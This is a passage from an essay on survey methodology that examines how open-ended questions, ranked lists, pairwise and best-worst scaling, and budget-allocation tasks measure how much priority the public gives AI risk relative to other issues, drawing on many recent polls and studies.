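Pollsters could produce better counts of AI answers with little extra work. AP-NORC already sorts its answers with software and has a person check the results, according to AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), a report on the December poll. Napolitan News Service (2025) used a tool built on Google's Gemini model to sort the answers of 2,000 registered voters. A pollster who has kept the original answers could go back through several years of them, count AI separately and split the people worried about jobs from those worried about extinction. Each poll would have a few dozen mentions of AI at most, so the pollster would need to combine many polls for the split to be informative.

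### What the answers measure

Political scientists have argued for decades about what people reveal when they name a problem. In *Issue Salience and Party Choice* (1971), David RePass argued for open questions because the issues people raise themselves are the ones on their minds, while questions about a fixed set of issues collect opinions on subjects that many respondents don't care about. He also found that the issues people raised helped explain how Americans voted. If he was right, the 1% is a fair sign that AI would decide few votes, however highly people rate it.

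One objection is that open questions favor people who express themselves easily. John Geer tested this in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988). He found that nearly everyone answered such questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to put their views into words. His finding may not apply to the 27% in Pew's mostly online poll, some of whom probably just didn't want to type.

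Christopher Wlezien raised a more serious difficulty in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005). A "most important problem" has to be important, but it also has to be a problem at the moment. An issue that people care about deeply can disappear from the answers when it is going well. Gallup's own figures on the economy fit this argument, up to a point:

| Month | Named an economic problem | Rated economic conditions "poor" |
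|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | 86% | 69% |
| February 2020 | 11% | 9% |
| July 2020 | 9% | 33% |
| July 2026 | 28% | 44% |

Few Americans named the economy as the most important problem in February 2020 because it was doing well, though they surely still thought it was important. By July 2020 a third of Americans rated the economy poor, but slightly fewer named an economic problem than in February, presumably because the COVID-19 pandemic and that summer's protests against racism came to mind first. Similarly, the share naming an economic problem fell from 39% in early September 2001 to 20% in October, even though the economy had not recovered, because the terrorist attacks of September 11 had given people another problem to name.

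This kind of question puts AI at a disadvantage in two ways. Human extinction is a possible future event, so a person could consider it the most important issue of the century without considering it a problem "facing this country today". AI also competes with high prices, immigration and a war, all of which are happening now.

News coverage affects the answers too. AP-NORC found that 2% of adults named abortion or women's rights in 2020, before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The figure was 16% in December 2024 and 4% a year later, but three-quarters of those people probably hadn't stopped caring about abortion. Mentions of health care rose from 33% to 41% over the same year, after a long government shutdown that was mostly about health care subsidies.

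But news coverage doesn't guarantee that people will name an issue. Senator Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, and 1% of Gallup's respondents named technology that month, the same as in August, although some may have been interviewed before the announcement. People may be more likely to name things that affect them directly, and hardly anyone has daily experience of an AI system escaping human control. In a study of 107 countries, Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) concluded that daily experiences and perceptions shaped national concerns more than external indicators alone. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country, and politics was the top answer in the United States and only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

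Some respondents may name the problem they think matters most to the nation, and others the one that matters most to them. A translator who has lost work to AI might still answer "the cost of living" because it affects more people. Robert Johns's *Measuring Issue Salience in British Elections* (2010) compares these interpretations of a similar question about the most important issue.

### How many people simply forget AI

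If salience were the whole explanation, reminding people of AI would sharply raise the share who name it. Pew's July poll shows how large a reminder's effect can be. Pew gave the other half of its sample, 1,761 people, the same question about candidates, but with five issues to choose from and a space to write in another.

| Issue | In their own words | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
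| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Don't know or no answer | 27% | 2% |

Health care's share grew proportionally far more than the shares of the other large issues when people chose from a list. The drop in missing answers explains only part of this, because health care also rose from about 5% to 19% among people who gave an answer. Some respondents must have wanted to hear about health care but didn't think of it when they saw an empty box. Others may have written "affordability" with their medical bills in mind, then picked health care when they saw it on the list.

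Fewer people also mentioned some issues when they were given a list that left them out than when they answered in their own words. Government ethics or Donald Trump was named by 11% in their own words, but only 3% wrote in either one when neither was on the list.

AI wasn't on Pew's list, so the poll can't show how many more people would have chosen it if it had been. But in a July poll of voters by the news outlet Puck, AI was on a list of 16 issues facing the country, and only 2% made it their first choice (Puck, 2026). That is barely more than the share who named AI in response to open questions. So forgetting to mention AI can't be the main reason so few people put it first. The open questions still provide little information about how many would put it third or fourth.

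### The same problem with climate change

Climate researchers faced this puzzle before AI researchers did. Most Americans told pollsters that global warming was serious, but almost nobody named it when Gallup asked for the most important problem. David Yeager, Jon Krosnick and colleagues suspected that the question's wording was the reason. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011), they compared Gallup's wording with versions that asked about the future of the world.

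About 1% of respondents named the environment or global warming when asked for the most important problem facing the country today. About 14% did when asked for the most important problem facing the world in the future. The share rose to about 25% when researchers asked for the most serious problem facing the world in the future "if nothing is done to stop it". The economy's share fell from about half of the answers to about a tenth.

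More than half of the increase appeared in the middle version, which changed the place and time but didn't mention what would happen if nobody acted. People evidently already had an opinion about the environment, but the traditional question was about something else.

The final wording measures how bad people expect a neglected problem to become, which is closer to belief than to priority in the strict sense, so 25% isn't the true measure of priority. Respondents have to imagine that nobody does anything, and a problem can be very serious under that assumption without deserving the next dollar of public money. For example, many governments already spend heavily on preventing epidemics, so someone might call a pandemic the most serious future problem "if nothing is done" and still think that schools need the money more.

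The change in wording should lead more people to name AI as well, because extinction from AI is also a global danger that lies mostly in the future. No pollster appears to have published results for Yeager's wording with AI counted separately. AI might not gain as much as the environment did, since Americans had been hearing about global warming for two decades by then. AI would also face stronger competition from climate change and nuclear war, which few people name when asked about the country today.

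### Open questions about human extinction

The closest evidence comes from surveys that asked people to name threats to humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such threats, asked people in the United States and the Netherlands to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents included AI (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*).

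Elsey and Moss ran their own, larger survey in Britain from July 31 to August 2, 2024. They asked 1,452 adults on Prolific to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. A language model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked the sorting by hand and weighted the results to match the British adult population. They counted any mention of AI or robots as AI and kept other technology separate, which makes their count of AI answers cleaner than those from the American polls on national problems.

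| Cause of extinction | Named freely (2024) | Picked from YouGov's list (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

(The free answers on nuclear weapons include other weapons of mass destruction.)

The 9% is several times higher than the figures for AI as a national problem, although the surveys differ in country and date. The main reason is probably that asking about extinction rules out most of the usual answers. Inflation and immigration can't plausibly wipe out humanity, so people who would have named them have to think of something else. The word "extinction" also reminds people of catastrophes, including those in films about robots. And nearly everyone gave three answers, more than twice as many as Gallup's respondents did, which gave AI more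 chances to be mentioned.

For the same reasons, the 9% doesn't measure priority. Someone who considers extinction almost impossible still has three spaces to fill, and may put AI in the last one. Elsey and Moss point out that their question doesn't measure how likely people thought each cause was.

People chose AI from YouGov's list nearly twice as often as they named it unprompted, even though they seem to have picked about two causes each from the list instead of three. Climate change fell from 58% unprompted to 38% on the list. Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons for AI's gain. Some people may never think of extinction from AI but find it plausible once they see it. Others may think of it but not say so for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list would reassure them that it was an acceptable answer. If that embarrassment is common, it should be stronger in a phone call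 with one of Gallup's interviewers than in an online form.

Limiting the number of answers can also create false differences between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party had not raised concerns about AI in its manifesto. Elsey and Moss treat this result with caution. These voters were much less likely to name climate change, which may have left them room for a less obvious answer even if they were no more worried about AI than anyone else.

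Climate change makes a useful yardstick across all these questions, because people named it in each of them:

| Question | Environment or climate change | AI or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026, country's most important problem | 1% | 1% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026, one issue for candidates | 1% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, December 2025, up to five problems | 12% | 3% |
| Elsey and Moss, Britain 2024, three causes of extinction | 58% | 9% |

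AI and the environment look about equally important to Americans in the first two rows, but when AP-NORC let people name up to five problems, four times as many named the environment. Gallup's question can't detect this difference because so few people rank either issue first. In AP-NORC's poll, 22% of Democrats named the environment but only 5% of Republicans did, so among Republicans it may have been barely ahead of technology.

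## Choosing from a list and ranking issues

When hardly anyone puts an issue first, pollsters can learn more by asking for a second choice. The polling firm Echelon Insights does this in a survey it runs with Puck. In June 2026 it asked 1,012 likely voters "which would you say is the biggest issue facing the country today?" and then which was the second biggest. Respondents saw 16 issues in random order and could also choose "something else". Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) gives these results, among others:

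| Issue | First choice | Second choice | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 29% | 17% | 46% |
| Political corruption | 14% | 15% | 29% |
| Jobs and the economy | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Health care | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Abortion | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| The environment and climate change | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1% | 3% | 4% |

(Some totals differ from the sum of the two choices because of rounding.)

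AI was one of seven issues that 1% of respondents chose first. With second choices included, those seven ranged from 2% to 6%, and AI tied for tenth place with taxes and drug abuse. AI also moved ahead of abortion, which more respondents chose first but few chose second.

Later in the survey, 43% of the same voters said AI would do humanity more harm than good. Since only 4% had listed AI, at least 39% of voters expected it to be harmful overall but considered two other issues bigger.

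AI's combined share was 3% in Puck's *April 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 4% in its *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026). Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so the difference is not clear evidence of a rise. Both are close to the 6% who listed AI among their top two issues in the poll that Jain reported.

These figures still say nothing about how the other 96% of voters ranked AI, and a top-three question would add only one more place.

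### Pairwise choices

Pairwise choices can show where AI ranks even when it falls in the middle of people's rankings. Sixteen issues make 120 pairs, which is too many to ask one person, but a pollster can give each respondent a few random pairs and combine the answers.

*Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems* (Lauderdale and Blumenau, 2023) used paired comparisons of 41 problems, ranging from inflation to shark attacks but not including AI. In January 2023, 2,304 Americans and 1,763 Britons each judged six of the 820 possible pairs. Only about six Americans saw each pair with the same question wording, but each problem appeared about 225 times per wording, paired with many different problems.

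The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each issue a score. If issues A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

chance of choosing A over B = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

If issues A and B have equal scores, the chance that a respondent chooses A over B is 50%, and if A's score is one point higher, it is 73%. Researchers find the scores that best fit all the choices, so they can compare two issues even if few people saw them together. Lauderdale and Blumenau used a variant that allowed a third answer, "They are about the same", which respondents chose for about a quarter of the pairs.

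They also randomly assigned people to different wordings. Some respondents chose which of two events was worse, such as one person dying from a shark attack or one person's standard of living falling because of rising prices. Others chose which was a worse problem in their country, or which should be the higher priority for the government. Averaged across the two countries, a death from a shark attack ranked 13th of 41 as a single event, but shark attacks ranked last as a national problem. Rising prices ranked 20th when described as an event affecting one person and second as a national problem.

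Lauderdale and Blumenau explain such differences with a simple model:

severity for society = number of cases × badness of each case

payoff from government action = severity for society × how effectively government can reduce the problem

Human extinction has no past cases to count, so a respondent would have to estimate its probability instead. Someone could think extinction from AI is the worst event on any list and still give it low priority, either because it seems unlikely or because governments seem unable to prevent it. A pollster who asks only which event is worse would miss both reasons. The wording about government priority is therefore the best of the three for comparing AI risk with other causes.

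### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling, the method that Trippenbach and colleagues used to test messages about AI, gets more information from each question because respondents pick both the most and the least important of several issues. The simplest score for an issue is

(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown

The score runs from −1, for an issue people always choose as least important, to +1, for one they always choose as most important.

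Suppose a voter ranks five issues in this order: cost of living, health care, AI, crime, taxes. A pollster can make five different sets of four by leaving out one issue at a time. If the voter answers consistently, the scores are:

| Issue | Times shown | Most important | Least important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Health care | 4 | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |
| AI | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
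| Crime | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Taxes | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

Five questions are enough to recover the voter's whole ranking, while a single-choice question would show only that the cost of living came first.

An average score can hide disagreement. AI could score zero across a whole sample because everyone ranked it in the middle, or because half ranked it first and half last. Such a split is a real possibility for political issues. In Lauderdale and Blumenau's study, American liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which single events were worst, but their rankings of government priorities were only weakly related, so a national average of those rankings may describe neither group well.

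PSB Insights, a polling company that sells a version of best-worst scaling, says its results shortly before the 2022 midterms pointed to very different outcomes from those predicted at the time. This is weak evidence that the method predicts elections better, because the company is describing its own product, but others can easily check and use the score.

### AI's place among 39 issues

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation by David Shor's polling firm Blue Rose Research, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in early 2026. It also reported that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

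Those two results are consistent, because an issue near the bottom has the most room to rise. If AI had started in last place, it would have climbed ten places and still been behind 28 other issues. The presentation doesn't give AI's starting position or explain how Blue Rose turned people's answers into a ranking. Blue Rose doesn't appear to have published a later position, so the ranking can't show whether AI continued to rise during the election campaign.

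In a March survey reported in the same presentation, 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that guns, abortion, child care, gas prices and climate change were among the issues ranked below AI. Echelon Insights' June survey also ranked AI above guns and abortion, but the April, June and July surveys all ranked climate change above AI.

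Differences in timing, samples or lists could explain the disagreement over climate change. Alternatively, a small group of people may rank climate change near the top, while more people rank AI somewhere in the middle. A question about people's top two issues would then favor climate change, and a full ranking could favor AI. This explanation fits AP-NORC's open-ended question, in which Democrats named the environment far more often than Republicans did. But it works only if Blue Rose's method took account of the middle of people's rankings, which is unclear.

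### Choosing the likeliest cause of extinction

In April 2023, about a month before CAIS published its statement, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. An estimated 42% picked nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. Climate change and an asteroid impact also ranked above AI.

Some people outside the 4% also took the danger seriously. In the same survey, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, so at least 18% thought this but considered another cause more likely. The share choosing AI also depended on how many causes people could pick. When YouGov allowed up to three that year, 17% included AI.

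About 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats picked AI. As with Reform UK voters in Britain, the difference may come from views on climate change, which Democrats were much more likely to pick.

In their daily lives, about 72% of the same adults worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI, 21% worried a fair amount, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good than to expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that harms such as job losses may be easier to imagine than extinction. It also pointed out that it had no figures on worry about other issues, so the 72% doesn't show whether people worried less about AI than about other things.

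These results date from less than five months after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show what people think in 2026. They measure belief and worry, not priority.

Few comparisons are more recent. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that about a quarter of Americans list AI among the top three causes of human extinction, compared with 7% in the Existential Risk Observatory survey that Elsey and Moss cited in 2024. "Aware" isn't quite the right word, because a person can know the arguments about AI and still think that three other causes are more likely.

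In Echelon Insights' *March 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 49% of 1,033 likely voters said they worried more about major job losses and economic disruption than about AI becoming so powerful that humans lose control. Another 33% said the reverse, and 18% chose neither. Earlier in the survey, the 469 voters with an unfavorable view of AI explained why in their own words. Lost jobs were mentioned by 21% and AI dominance by 6%. Voters thus chose loss of control from a list much more often than they raised it themselves, although only those with an unfavorable view of AI answered the open question. Neither result shows how loss of control would rank against health care or crime.

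### Why the list matters

The main issue question in that March survey by Echelon Insights listed 15 issues but not AI, and 7% of voters chose "something else" as their first or second choice. In April, with AI added to the list, 3% chose AI and 6% still chose "something else". The small drop suggests that many of the people who would have chosen AI in March picked a listed issue instead of writing it in, though the March results don't show how many.

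Leaving out a popular issue can also inflate the figures for the rest. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) gives combined first and second choices from four surveys between February 2025 and February 2026. Government corruption got between 27% and 36% in three of them and was missing from the other:

| Issue | With corruption on the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
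| Threats to democracy | 29–33% | 37% |
| Inflation and the cost of living | 26–29% | 34% |
| Government spending and debt | 17–23% | 26% |
| National security | 7–8% | 12% |

All four issues had their highest share when corruption wasn't an option. The surveys took place at different times and didn't all cover the same congressional districts, so the missing option may not be the only reason. But people who would have chosen corruption had to choose something else, and a reader who saw only the survey without that option might have thought that threats to democracy were unusually pressing.

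Splitting one issue into two can change which issue comes first, even when voters' priorities stay the same. In Puck's July survey, 29% of voters chose the cost of living first and 17% chose political corruption. If the list had offered "food prices" and "housing costs" instead of the cost of living, and those 29% had divided evenly between them, each would have had about 15% and corruption would have come first.

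From July 2023 to February 2024, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters for their top three issues and listed "jobs and the economy" separately from inflation. Immigration took the lead in the second half of January, but Phares (2024) found in *Inflation and the Economy Consistently Rank as Top Issues Among Likely Voters* that a single economic category would have led throughout.

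The firm then asked voters to pick just one issue in a survey on January 19–21, 2024. "Jobs and the economy" got 17% and inflation got 11%, although inflation had usually been ahead when voters could pick three. The new question also asked about choosing a candidate instead of what Congress should focus on, so the number of picks may not be the only reason for the reversal. About a quarter of those who chose "jobs and the economy" said in a follow-up that they mainly meant inflation, and counting them raised inflation's share to 15%.

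A week later, the firm merged the two options, and 27% of voters chose the economic category. About half of them, or 14% of all voters, mainly meant inflation. Phares concluded that merging the options gave the most accurate results. But once voters had explained their choice, the figure for inflation was almost the same whether or not the options were merged, so the follow-up question seems to account for most of the improvement in accuracy.

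A follow-up question could be just as useful for AI. Data for Progress let people who chose the economy give "losing jobs to automation" as their reason. In the June survey by Echelon Insights, 23% of voters put "jobs and the economy" in their top two. If one in ten of them had mainly been thinking of AI, and none had also picked AI, counting them would have raised the share with AI in their top two from 4% to about 6%, though the added voters would have been worried about work rather than extinction.

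Long lists can also lower AI's rank by splitting the economy into several issues, each of which can rank above AI. If five of the 28 issues ahead of AI in Blue Rose's ranking had been versions of the cost of living, merging them into one would have moved AI from 29th of 39 to 25th of 35. An issue's ranks on different lists therefore can't be compared directly.

Changes to a long-running poll can make its results hard to compare over time. Since June 2025, YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US* has shown respondents the whole list at once. Before that, respondents rated each issue and then chose among those they had rated equally important. YouGov also relabeled some options, such as "the economy", which became "jobs and the economy". A jump around that date could come from the new format even if opinion stayed the same.

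### Order and distance

Like any ranking, one person's best-worst scores can fail to show how much more one issue matters to that person than another. In the example above, AI would score zero whether the voter thought the top three issues were almost equally urgent or cared about little except prices.

Repeated choices can give some idea of how much more important a person considers one issue than another. *Measuring Individual-level Issue Importance with Repeated Binary-choice Questions* proposes using a series of pairwise choices to estimate how much weight each person gives each issue. In simulations, the method recovered the order of the issues and the strength of people's preferences, even with limited data. With real respondents, its results were consistent with their answers to a conventional question about the most important issue.

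For a whole population, the distance between two issues' Bradley-Terry scores also shows how reliably people choose one over the other. If 52% of people choose AI over crime, the scores differ by only 0.08. If 90% do, they differ by 2.2. The distance doesn't show how much more people care about the issue they choose. If everyone thought health care was very slightly more important than AI, and might spend $100 on health care for every $99 on AI, health care could still win every time, and the model would put the two issues very far apart.

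## Dividing a fixed budget among causes

Unlike rankings, budget-allocation tasks can measure how much more priority people give one issue than another. They also force trade-offs, because a respondent with 100 points to divide can give AI risk ten more only by taking ten from something else. The average shares also add up to 100, so a cause can't score highly just because respondents are generous to everything on the list.

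### Whole budgets and the next dollar

A budget question can cover the whole budget or only extra money, and the answers may be very different. Suppose a person thinks the government should spend $60 of every $100 on health care and $3 on AI safety, and believes it now spends $60 and $1. If a pollster asks this person to divide the whole budget, AI safety will get one of the smallest shares. If the pollster asks where the next dollar should go, the person may choose AI safety, because they think health care already gets as much as it should.

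A small share of the whole budget is therefore not evidence that people oppose new spending on AI. Choosing AI for the next dollar also doesn't mean that AI should get the next billion, because the person in the example would stop favoring AI once it had $3.

For a legislator deciding how to use a budget surplus, how people would spend additional money matters more than how they would divide the whole budget. The division of the whole budget is closer to what people usually mean by priority, which is how much of a government's work should go to a problem. Pollsters can study both by asking what share each cause gets now and what share it should get, although answers about current shares depend on what respondents know about public spending.

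### How much people would spend to prevent extinction

The most detailed evidence on spending concerns human extinction from any cause, not AI specifically. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report five studies of 2,147 people in total:

| Study | Respondents | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, July 2022 | 185 Americans | Spending, and how likely extinction is |
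| 1b, February 2023 | 143 people in China | How likely extinction is |
| 2, March 2024 | 251 Americans | Ranking of eight issues |
| 3, January 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Effect of thinking about a smaller disaster first |
| 4, March 2023 | 568 Americans | Effect of a lesson on weighing risks |

The researchers recruited American respondents through Prolific and Chinese respondents through Lucid, so the results may not match public opinion in either country.

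In Study 1a, respondents estimated what percentage of global income the world spends on reducing the risk of human extinction, then said what percentage it should spend. The median estimate of current spending was 2%, and the median for desired spending was 11%. The means were higher, at 7% and 23%, because some people named very large shares. Global income was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the medians amount to about $2 trillion a year in estimated spending and $11 trillion in desired spending.

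Respondents set a share for one cause without having to say what would be cut, so this wasn't a budget-allocation task. If they had answered the same question about schools, hunger and climate change, their shares might have added up to far more than 100%. The answers suggest people want more spent on preventing extinction, but they don't show that people would cut anything else to fund it.

Study 2 did make people compare causes, by asking them to rank eight issues in order of importance for society:

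| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Improving health care | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

Extinction ranked sixth of the eight issues, but people disagreed about it more than about any other. The standard deviation of its ranks, a measure of how widely they were spread, was 2.73. It would have been about 2.29 if equal numbers of people had put extinction in each of the eight places. A disproportionate number must therefore have put it near the top or bottom, so sixth place doesn't describe a typical respondent's view.

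### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman and colleagues also asked people how likely extinction was within about a century, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become "the very highest priority" of governments and society:

| | United States (Study 1a) | China (Study 1b) |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Median chance needed to make it the top priority | 30% | 40% |
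| Share of people whose needed chance was above their estimate | 71.4% | 64.3% |

Neither the estimates nor the thresholds showed a statistically significant difference between the two countries. In both, most people put the chance of extinction below their own threshold for making it the top priority.

Yet 62.7% of the same Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority of governments and society in general". At least 34% of them must therefore have agreed with this while giving probabilities that implied the opposite. Acquiescence could explain some of these contradictions. Other people may have taken "very highest priority" to mean "extremely important", or may have had no clear idea what chance of extinction would be high enough to make it the top priority. The agreement item seems a poor measure of how many people would put reducing this risk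 first.

Study 3 tested whether people would give extinction higher priority after thinking harder about its scale. Half of the 1,000 respondents first considered a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely the disaster would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then answered the same question about extinction. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who hadn't considered the city.

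Next, all the respondents divided their support between preventing extinction and each of five current issues: health care, education, law and order, transportation, and homelessness. The scale ran from −3 (strongly prioritize the current issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize preventing extinction). People who had considered the city had lowered their threshold, but their priorities did not differ significantly from those of the others, with averages of 0.64 and 0.54 respectively.

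In Study 4, Coleman and colleagues gave half the respondents a 10–15 minute lesson on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. One example was a volcanic eruption that was unlikely but deadly enough to justify the cost of preparing for it. The lesson didn't change people's priorities, even though their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, versus 12% in the group without it. The researchers suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed. Another possibility is that people didn't see how to apply a short lesson about volcanoes to something as vast as extinction.

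The average priority scores in Study 4 were about −0.7 in both groups, meaning that people leaned toward the current issues. In Study 3, they had leaned slightly toward preventing extinction. Both studies used the same five issues and recruited Americans from the same website within three months. One difference is that respondents in Study 4 estimated the chance of extinction before comparing it with other issues, while those in Study 3 did so afterward. Writing down a number like 5% may make extinction feel less pressing. This is only a guess because nobody randomized the order, but the change from one side of the scale to the other is a reason not to rely on a single comparison.

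Reducing extinction risk fared better in an earlier study of 183 Americans, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Respondents rated whether funding this work was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education, health care and social security. The average was 5.43 on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant "much more important". The question grouped those areas together, so respondents didn't have to put reducing extinction risk above health care in particular, as they would have in Study 2's ranking.

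None of these results measures the priority people give to AI risk. Studies 3 and 4 mentioned advanced AI only as one possible cause of extinction, along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. The 11% of global income was for preventing extinction from every cause, and the answers don't show how much of it people would spend on AI risk. People might also want that spending to do more than prevent extinction, since some would want money for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

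### Budgets that name AI

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of any country's adults to divide a fixed budget among causes that included AI risk. The nearest example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. In a survey of people involved in the movement, respondents on average divided resources as follows:

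| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risks | 23.2% |
| Farm animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other risks to humanity's existence | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

AI came second, but its position depends on how the causes are grouped. If the two animal causes are combined, they get 23.8% and AI falls to third. If AI is combined with the other risks to humanity's existence, that category gets 39.2% and comes first. These totals come from regrouping the same answers, and respondents might have answered differently if the survey had offered the combined categories.

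The 23.2% figure is weak evidence of the general public's priorities, because concern about AI is unusually common in the effective altruism movement. *EA Survey 2024* shows that members of the movement have given AI risk steadily higher priority since the survey first included it.

*Pulse 2024*, a Rethink Priorities survey of American adults, asked respondents to rate how important each cause was and how much they would support donating to it, rather than to divide a budget. Farmed animal welfare came last for importance, but support for donating to it was slightly higher than for AI risk. Perhaps people think charities can do more for animals, or that governments and AI companies should pay for AI safety. A question about donations could therefore make AI look like a lower priority than a question about taxes would.

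Ratings like these also allow direct comparisons between causes. Rethink Priorities used the survey to estimate that about 69% of American adults would support donating to cancer research more than donating to global health. A similar estimate for AI risk and cancer research would be easier to interpret than two average ratings, but it would not show how many dollars people would move from one to the other.

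Economists sometimes measure priority by willingness to pay, the most people would give up to get something. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* calculates this for AI without a survey. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that comes to $5,000 a year, and the paper concludes that spending 5% of GDP every year could be justified.

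That calculation shows what spending would follow from an assumed level of risk and the usual value of a life, but not what spending voters would accept. A survey could ask people whether they would pay a randomly varied amount of extra tax, such as $100 a year, to halve the risk, but few surveys of this kind seem to exist for AI.

### The tendency to split evenly

The main weakness of budget tasks is that many people divide the budget fairly evenly among the causes listed. A respondent who has no opinion and splits 100 points equally will give AI 20 points on a list of five causes and 10 on a list of ten. AI's share would halve even though the respondent's view of AI hadn't changed.

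Suppose a share *e* of respondents split their points evenly among *k* causes, and the others give AI an average of *x* points. AI's overall average will be

*e* × 100/*k* + (1 − *e*) × *x*

If 40% of respondents split 100 points evenly among the causes and everyone else gives AI 5 points, AI's average will be 11 points with five causes and 7 with ten. Even splits pull every cause's average toward an equal share, so they make unpopular causes look more important than they are and popular ones less important.

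Pollsters could check for even splitting by giving random halves of the sample lists of different lengths. In the example, the four-point drop between the two lists would show that 40% of respondents split their points evenly. But this works only if careful respondents give AI the same number of points on both lists. They would probably move some points from AI to the five new causes, and the estimate of 40% would then be too high.

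People split a budget too evenly even when they have all the facts. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to imagine running an organization with $100 million to spend on three independent dangers, each of which could end humanity. Respondents saw how likely each danger was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. Their goal was to maximize the chance that humanity would survive all three.

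The chance of surviving several independent dangers is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so splitting a budget evenly can leave humanity less likely to survive than spending it all on one danger. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving one danger and an 80% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either one would raise its figure to 90%. Spending everything on the first gives a 72% chance of surviving both (90% × 80%). Splitting the money evenly gives about 64% (75% × 85%), if half the budget achieves half the gain.

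In the first experiment, 783 people each completed six such problems with varying numbers. On a measure of evenness that reaches 1.10 for a perfect three-way split, the average allocations scored 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best possible ones. Averaging exaggerates evenness, because if half the people spent everything on one danger and half on another, the average would look like a balanced split. But individuals also responded too weakly to the facts. The researchers fitted a simple model to the choices and estimated that people gave about 80% of the ideal weight to how much the money would help, but only about a quarter to how likely humanity was to survive without it.

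The result suggests that someone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than pandemics may still give the two similar amounts. Respondents in an ordinary poll would have less information than these participants, and probably less reason to think hard about their answers.

### What people know about costs

Few people know how much governments spend on different causes, and the amounts are hard to picture. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which people struggled to grasp the sizes of government programs, including the thousandfold difference between a million and a billion. They understood the figures better when the researchers scaled them down to thousands or less. Asking people to divide $100 is therefore better than asking them to divide a real budget of trillions, but it doesn't show them how much each cause gets now.

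Pollsters could show current spending next to each cause. This would help with questions about where the next dollar should go, but respondents might then treat the existing budget as the sensible starting point and change little. Pollsters could instead show the figures to a random half of the sample and see whether AI's share differs between the two halves.

Answers also depend on whether people think money would help. In Study 1a by Coleman and colleagues, 92.4% said humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. A person could hold that view and still believe that another billion dollars would achieve nothing. They would then give AI no money even if they considered it the greatest danger on the list.

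Other people may assume that AI safety must be expensive because a catastrophe would be expensive. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) calls this "cost conflation" and reports an experiment in which people assumed that costlier disasters were also costlier to prevent. For AI, this assumption could be badly wrong. A law requiring companies to test their systems might cost the government little, because the companies would pay most of the cost. Someone who understood this might give AI 2 points out of 100 and still want the law passed before anything else on the list.

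Budget tasks therefore suit causes like health care, where governments mainly act by spending, better than causes where governments mainly act by making rules. Pollsters could ask respondents to divide 100 hours of a legislature's time instead of $100. They would still have to make trade-offs, but they wouldn't have to guess what each solution costs.

### Quadratic voting

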